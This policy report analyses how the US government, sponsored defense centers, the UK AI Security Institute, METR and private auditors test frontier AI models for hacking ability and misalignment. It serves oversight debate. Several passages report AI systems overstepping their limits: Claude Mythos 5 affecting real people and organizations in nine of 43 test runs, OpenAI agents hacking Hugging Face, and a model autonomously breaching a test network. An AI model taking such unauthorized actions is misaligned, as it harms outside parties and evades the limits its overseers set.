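The government can publish a threshold and still keep its methods classified, as it does with export controls. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades listed figures such as the key lengths of encryption products, so that companies could work out their obligations. She argues that an AI developer should likewise be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will want to review its model.

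The NSA could do this in words, for example by stating that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Some developers would then try to stay just below the line, but that is hard to do precisely without seeing the tasks, and a model that could not break into such a network would be less dangerous anyway. The main difficulty is that people could argue about whether a model fits a written description, which they could not do with a key length.

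As with NNSA's findings on Claude, criminals could use a published score to choose a model, at least until the developer has strengthened its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute already publishes how well named models perform at hacking, but not the answers to its tasks. The NSA might find something more sensitive than the British have, but it could withhold that finding and still release an overall score. Comparing the two governments' results would then be an easy way to check both.

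Developers have a fair reason to hide the existence of a review while it is under way, because competitors would learn from it that a new model was nearly ready. That reason no longer applies once the model is released. If the review stays secret after that, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA skipped it for a favored company, or whether a developer announced three good results and withheld two bad ones.

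### The National Security Agency's double role

The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director decides which models are covered. Under the broader reading of the order, the director also sets the threshold. Hickok objects that an intelligence agency whose culture depends on secrecy now assesses the most powerful models and helps choose who gets them early. She says the order gives GAO no role, requires no public summary for Congress, and gives smaller companies and researchers no way to learn whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently.

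The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it. The covered label brings early access, which gives the agency a reason to apply it generously. But the NSA also faces pressure in the other direction, because it belongs to the Defense Department, whose secretary wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. A finding that a model needed more safeguards could delay that. Nobody has shown that either interest has affected a decision, but the decisions are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to know.

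Supporters of the arrangement can point out that few other agencies know as much as the NSA about how skilled attackers work. A tester without that knowledge might build a benchmark that measures the wrong things. Brianna Rosen, who directs research on frontier security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the classified benchmarks and the process for identifying covered models important steps toward a more systematic approach. The NSA also shares the work on the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA. Its director cannot block a release under the order, so the director's power is much weaker than a regulator's.

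Even within the administration, officials disagreed about whether to route testing through the NSA, CNN reported in an August story carried by KEYT. Opponents argued that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. A White House official told CNN that the president's team was "working closely together to balance innovation and security."

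The NSA's expertise is a convincing reason for it to write the tasks, but a less convincing reason for it to make the final decision, because comparing a score with a threshold takes little knowledge of espionage. CISA or NIST could make that comparison with a few cleared staff.

Many agencies both set a standard and apply it, as the government does with drugs, and this is not improper in itself. But Hickok notes that in such fields the public usually gets some mix of published criteria, a chance to comment, and records that a court or an independent expert can later review. A company that disagrees with a drug decision can read the reasons and challenge them. An AI developer whose staff lack clearances, however, might not learn how its model scored, because the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate."

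The duty to consult other officials is a weak check because they all serve the same president and the order lets none of them overrule the director. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October. Clayton oversees the NSA, so a dispute about its testing could go to an official who already has a stake in the agency's success.

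### Partial remedies

Public summaries would be the least burdensome option. De Mooy proposes yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. She also wants each review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as "proceed" or "proceed with conditions," with written reasons. These summaries would make it much harder to quietly skip a review or misdescribe one.

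Summaries would not reveal whether the benchmark was any good. In the example of the faulty network, a summary would accurately state that the NSA had tested the model and found it below the threshold, but it would still mislead readers.

**Cleared outside reviewers** could catch that kind of mistake. Suppose a reviewer picks 15 of the 50 tasks at random and tries to solve each one with expert help. The chance of picking at least one of the six impossible tasks is

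$$1 - \frac{\binom{44}{15}}{\binom{50}{15}} \approx 0.90.$$

In two weeks, a small team might therefore have a good chance of finding a fault that the benchmark's builders had missed for a year. The reviewers would need to choose the tasks themselves, because the NSA could otherwise steer them toward the ones it had checked most carefully.

Bearman points out that the order gives outside evaluators no apparent role, and recommends standards under which qualified evaluators could access models. O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts who already have security clearances. He intends it for emergencies, but the same experts could audit a benchmark at other times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding FFRDCs as assessors.

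Reviewers with clearances still depend on the government and cannot show the public their evidence. If a review team said only that it was "satisfied," readers would have to trust a second opinion they could not check. The team would be more useful if it could publish how many tasks it checked, how many faults it found and whether the NSA corrected them. None of this information would help a hacker.

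**Reports to Congress** can include details that a public summary has to leave out. GAO's auditors regularly work with classified material and could check whether the NSA had treated two companies with similar scores alike. De Mooy suggests that if the reviewing agencies fail to report, they should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures should send the whole program back to Congress for renewal. Her proposals would probably need a statute, because a later president could cancel a duty created only by executive order.

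In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal AI safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would provide for independent audits and security tests of frontier models. The House bill that would write CAISI into law would make the center more secure, but officials could still tell it to stop publishing unless the law also required it to publish.

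A classified report to Congress is also hard to scrutinize, because few congressional staff have both the clearance to read it and the training to question a benchmark. The nuclear stockpile reports partly solve this problem by including the red team's criticisms alongside the director's conclusion, so readers do not have to find the weak points themselves. A report on the AI benchmark could likewise include the outside reviewers' objections in their own words.

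## Sponsored centers compared with federal staff and private auditors

Executive Order 14409 leaves the secret hacking benchmark to federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, has published one proposal to have existing defense centers run the benchmark and another to create a new center for AI at the Commerce Department. Government staff and the nonprofit METR already do similar work, and Congress is considering bills that would require outside audits of AI developers.

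### Defense centers as assessors

In a proposal that the Federation of American Scientists published on October 9, 2026, Mingyan Liu shares the concern about the NSA's double role. Liu recommends that the Defense Department name qualified FFRDCs as assessors, for example MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute.

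The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes how the centers would test models. Agencies would write the benchmark as they do now. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would issue a task order to one of the centers, and the developer would give that center access directly. The center would run the tests on isolated computers, keep full logs and send its sponsor a classified report. For each standard, it would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

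Liu suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The work would take roughly 38 to 58 staff-years annually, of which 20 to 30 would go to testing 15 to 30 models. That is about one staff-year per model, or 1,810 hours. The order gives the government at most 30 days with a model, which is about 21 working days, so each test would need

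$$\frac{1{,}810}{21 \times 8} \approx 11\ \text{people}$$

working full time. If a developer left the testers only three days, the same work would take about 75 people. A center in that position could honestly report "undetermined," which is better than a guess.

The total is less than 1 percent of the department's cap on staff-years. But demand already exceeds the cap, so the new tests would displace other work unless an intelligence program with its own limit funded them.

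The model for this division of labor is FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, in which outside assessors test a product and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. The comparison is imperfect because a FedRAMP assessor usually works for the cloud company, while Liu's assessors would work for the department that makes the decision.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. The cybersecurity agency CISA set up an industry partnership in 2021 without clear criteria for joining. The partnership's first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join.

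### Whom the assessors would answer to

Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the result because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. This gives them an advantage over testers that developers hire. But the regulation restricts outside work without banning it, and MITRE invited private companies to its AI lab in 2024. The Defense Department could prevent conflicts of interest by barring its assessors from accepting money or free computing from any developer whose models they test.

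Dependence on the government is a bigger problem. All four centers have sponsors in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The tie is closest at IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, because the NSA itself sponsors it. That center would run the NSA's benchmark and report the results to the NSA, whose director would then decide what they meant.

The other three are less closely tied to the NSA, but just as closely tied to the department. The under secretary for research and engineering, who approves the renewal of every defense center, also oversees efforts to speed new commercial models into military use. If Lincoln Laboratory found that the next version of a model on GenAI.mil exceeded the threshold, it would be reporting this to a department that wanted the model immediately and that had ended all of IDA's work for the testing office within weeks in 2025.

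Liu's plan also has no step for checking the benchmark. If some tasks were impossible, as in the earlier example, a center's staff might notice the pattern after testing 10 models. But they would then have to tell the NSA that its benchmark was faulty and that some earlier decisions might be wrong.

Liu accepts that the centers are not perfectly insulated but argues, persuasively, that they would still improve on the present arrangement because someone outside the deciding office would produce the record. At present, if the director decides that a powerful model is not covered, there may be no written disagreement. Under the proposal, an inspector general could compare the decision with a signed-off report and its logs.

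The record protects candor only if someone outside the department reads it, and Liu's reports would go only to the department. Congress could require each center to send its reports to the director and to the intelligence and armed services committees on the same day, and require the director to explain any departure from them in writing. This would not reveal any tasks to the public. The law could also let each center choose a sample of tasks to check for itself.

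A different sponsor would help too. The Department of Homeland Security's centers would not be much better, because CISA, which is part of the department, also helps write the benchmark. NIST has only a consulting role and already sponsors the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, but MITRE runs that center and depends on the Pentagon for much of its income. Livermore has a sponsor outside the group that writes the benchmark, though its staff use Claude every day. Whichever center did the work, several years of protected funding would be safer than the one-year pilot that Liu suggests if money is short. Under the pilot, the center would be asking for renewal just as it delivered its first unwelcome findings.

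### A new center at the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory. Its staff would develop ways to measure and compare models, help write international standards, and look for weaknesses such as hidden backdoors and leaks of sensitive data. They would also advise on which models and chips need export controls and respond quickly to urgent security problems.

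A prototype of the proposed laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has an annual budget of about $130 million. Either version could avoid the enormous cost of training frontier models by testing existing ones.

The ban on new centers applies only to the Defense Department, so Commerce could set one up, but not quickly. Recent centers have taken about 18 months. NIST, for example, announced its plan for the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the final contract to MITRE in September 2014. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, get a White House review, choose a contractor and negotiate a sponsoring agreement. In 18 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold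 if it doubled every 4.7 months, the rate the British estimated.

A new center would have some advantages for independence, because it could write a conflict-of-interest policy for AI from the start and would have no existing deployment of a developer's model to protect. The federation also cites experts who thought the best sponsors set a laboratory's objectives and let its scientists choose the methods. CAISI would provide the in-house expertise that the regulation requires a sponsor to have.

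But the laboratory's mission would create a conflict of its own, because the federation wants it to help promote exports of American AI as well as find security problems in American models. A report that a leading US model was easy to hijack would serve the security goal but damage the export goal. The proposal also promises researchers freedom to publish, which might be hard to guarantee because the sponsor would be the department whose own testers have stopped publishing reports on leading models.

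The two proposals also differ on existing centers. Liu treats the Software Engineering Institute as ready to assess frontier models. The case for the National AI Laboratory rests partly on the claim that the institute's AI work concentrates on defense and does not include comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. Both could be right if the institute has the skills for a narrow hacking test but not for a comprehensive evaluation. The Defense Department should find out what the institute can do before assigning it the work.

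### Testing by government staff

Liu passes over CAISI because its budget is too small to test so many models within 30 days and because it is not a national security agency. Neither reason is decisive, since CAISI has already completed dozens of evaluations and can test models in classified settings. The low end of Liu's first-year budget is three times CAISI's 2026 appropriation, so giving CAISI that money would remove much of the first objection.

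Capacity would matter even more if testing became compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, examined a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, the requirement would only delay the release briefly. The institute still saw a case for government testing because, with only about five frontier developers, it could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing.

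Britain's AI Security Institute shows that government testers can publish their results. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to ministers much as CAISI's staff answer to the commerce secretary. On December 1, 2026, it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that specialists had reviewed for security, with no deliberately planted way in.

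GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. These results imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's true success rate on this network is above about 78 percent.

The test results do not show that the model would succeed as often against a real company. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute disclosed these limits, so readers could judge the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses now. The public could not have received that warning from a classified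 score.

The institute has also disclosed an embarrassing mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute reported this on August 4 and no longer gives models internet access in its cyber tests.

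This is better evidence of candor than a report on someone else's product, because the institute's own test design was partly to blame. British testers might still be less frank about a major British developer. The leading developers are American, so British ministers have less at stake in a bad result than US officials do.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. On October 20, 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

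METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public risk report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and the public could not see those examples.

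METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, but they know it exists, which is more than the public learns when an FFRDC files a report with its sponsor.

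So far, METR has not lost its access by criticizing Anthropic. METR examined the company's February 2026 report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. In October, Anthropic gave METR more access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators would work in the company's offices with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic would no longer be able to veto what they published.

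Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard for independence under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than a firm that Anthropic pays. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But Anthropic still grants METR access voluntarily, and METR could do little of this evaluation work without that access.

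Developers sometimes also provide resources. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for $400,000 of model use in METR's investigation of the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. Reconstructing such an incident may take a lot of computing, but Liu wants to avoid payments from the company under investigation.

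Private auditors also raise security concerns. Attackers stole a METR key for public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer or the NSA might reasonably prefer a center with classified computers for its most dangerous material.

### Private auditors and the bills that would require them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for private audits. It proposes that auditors examine a whole AI company, including the models it uses only internally, how it protects secrets and how it makes safety decisions. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how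 to do that.

The main weakness of private auditing is that an auditor has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. To address this, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardize contracts so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors and urgent work on other ways to pay them. Some of the group work for organizations that could win auditing contracts, including METR and Apollo Research, so their case for a private auditing industry deserves some caution. The safeguards are still useful, and most would suit an FFRDC too.

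The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on outside assessors that the companies select. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry group, describes developers as bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. That may be efficient, but it also lets a developer keep assessors away from a model it is worried about.

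Congress could make audits compulsory. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that members of both parties had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. The sponsors drew the bill from the broader Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925. A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

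Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor as of September 17. With so little of the term left, supporters of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. California may act before Congress does, since Stan reported that the state had passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verification organizations by 2028.

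### What each kind of tester can offer

The entries for private auditors describe plans more than experience.

| Tester | Who pays | Who can end the work | Access to models | Access to secrets | Publication | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored centers | Mostly the sponsor and other agencies | The sponsor or the office that ordered the test | Directly from developers that volunteer, under the Federation of American Scientists plan | Cleared staff and secure facilities | Usually needs the sponsor's approval | Weeks to start at an existing center; about 18 months to create one |
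| Government staff | Congress for CAISI; the British government for its institute | Their political superiors | Voluntary agreements for CAISI; models without safeguards for the AI Security Institute | Classified testing at CAISI | CAISI has stopped; the British institute continues | More than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026 |
| METR | Outside funders; OpenAI covered model use in one inquiry, as Stan reported | A developer, by withdrawing access | Similar to an employee's at Anthropic | Company secrets | Conclusions, with some evidence redacted | About two months to review Anthropic's August risk report |
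| Private auditors | Usually the company, though Brundage and colleagues want alternatives | The company, by hiring someone else | By contract, unless a law requires it | Company secrets under confidentiality agreements | Summaries or redacted reports | California's certification is due by 2028 |

A classified hacking test would realistically be run by either a sponsored center or government staff. A sponsored center can probably add specialists faster, but the government's CAISI does not need a sponsor's renewal and already has agreements with the main developers. Neither has to publish, so moving the NSA's benchmark from one to the other would add little public credibility.

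At Anthropic, METR's staff can read internal reports and ask employees how a safeguard works in practice, whereas a center that runs a fixed benchmark learns only how one model performed. A model could score below the NSA's threshold while its developer's monitoring was too weak to notice an agent breaking into another company. To detect weak monitoring as well as models that exceed the threshold, the government would need both inspections and benchmarks, from testers that the same official could not silence.
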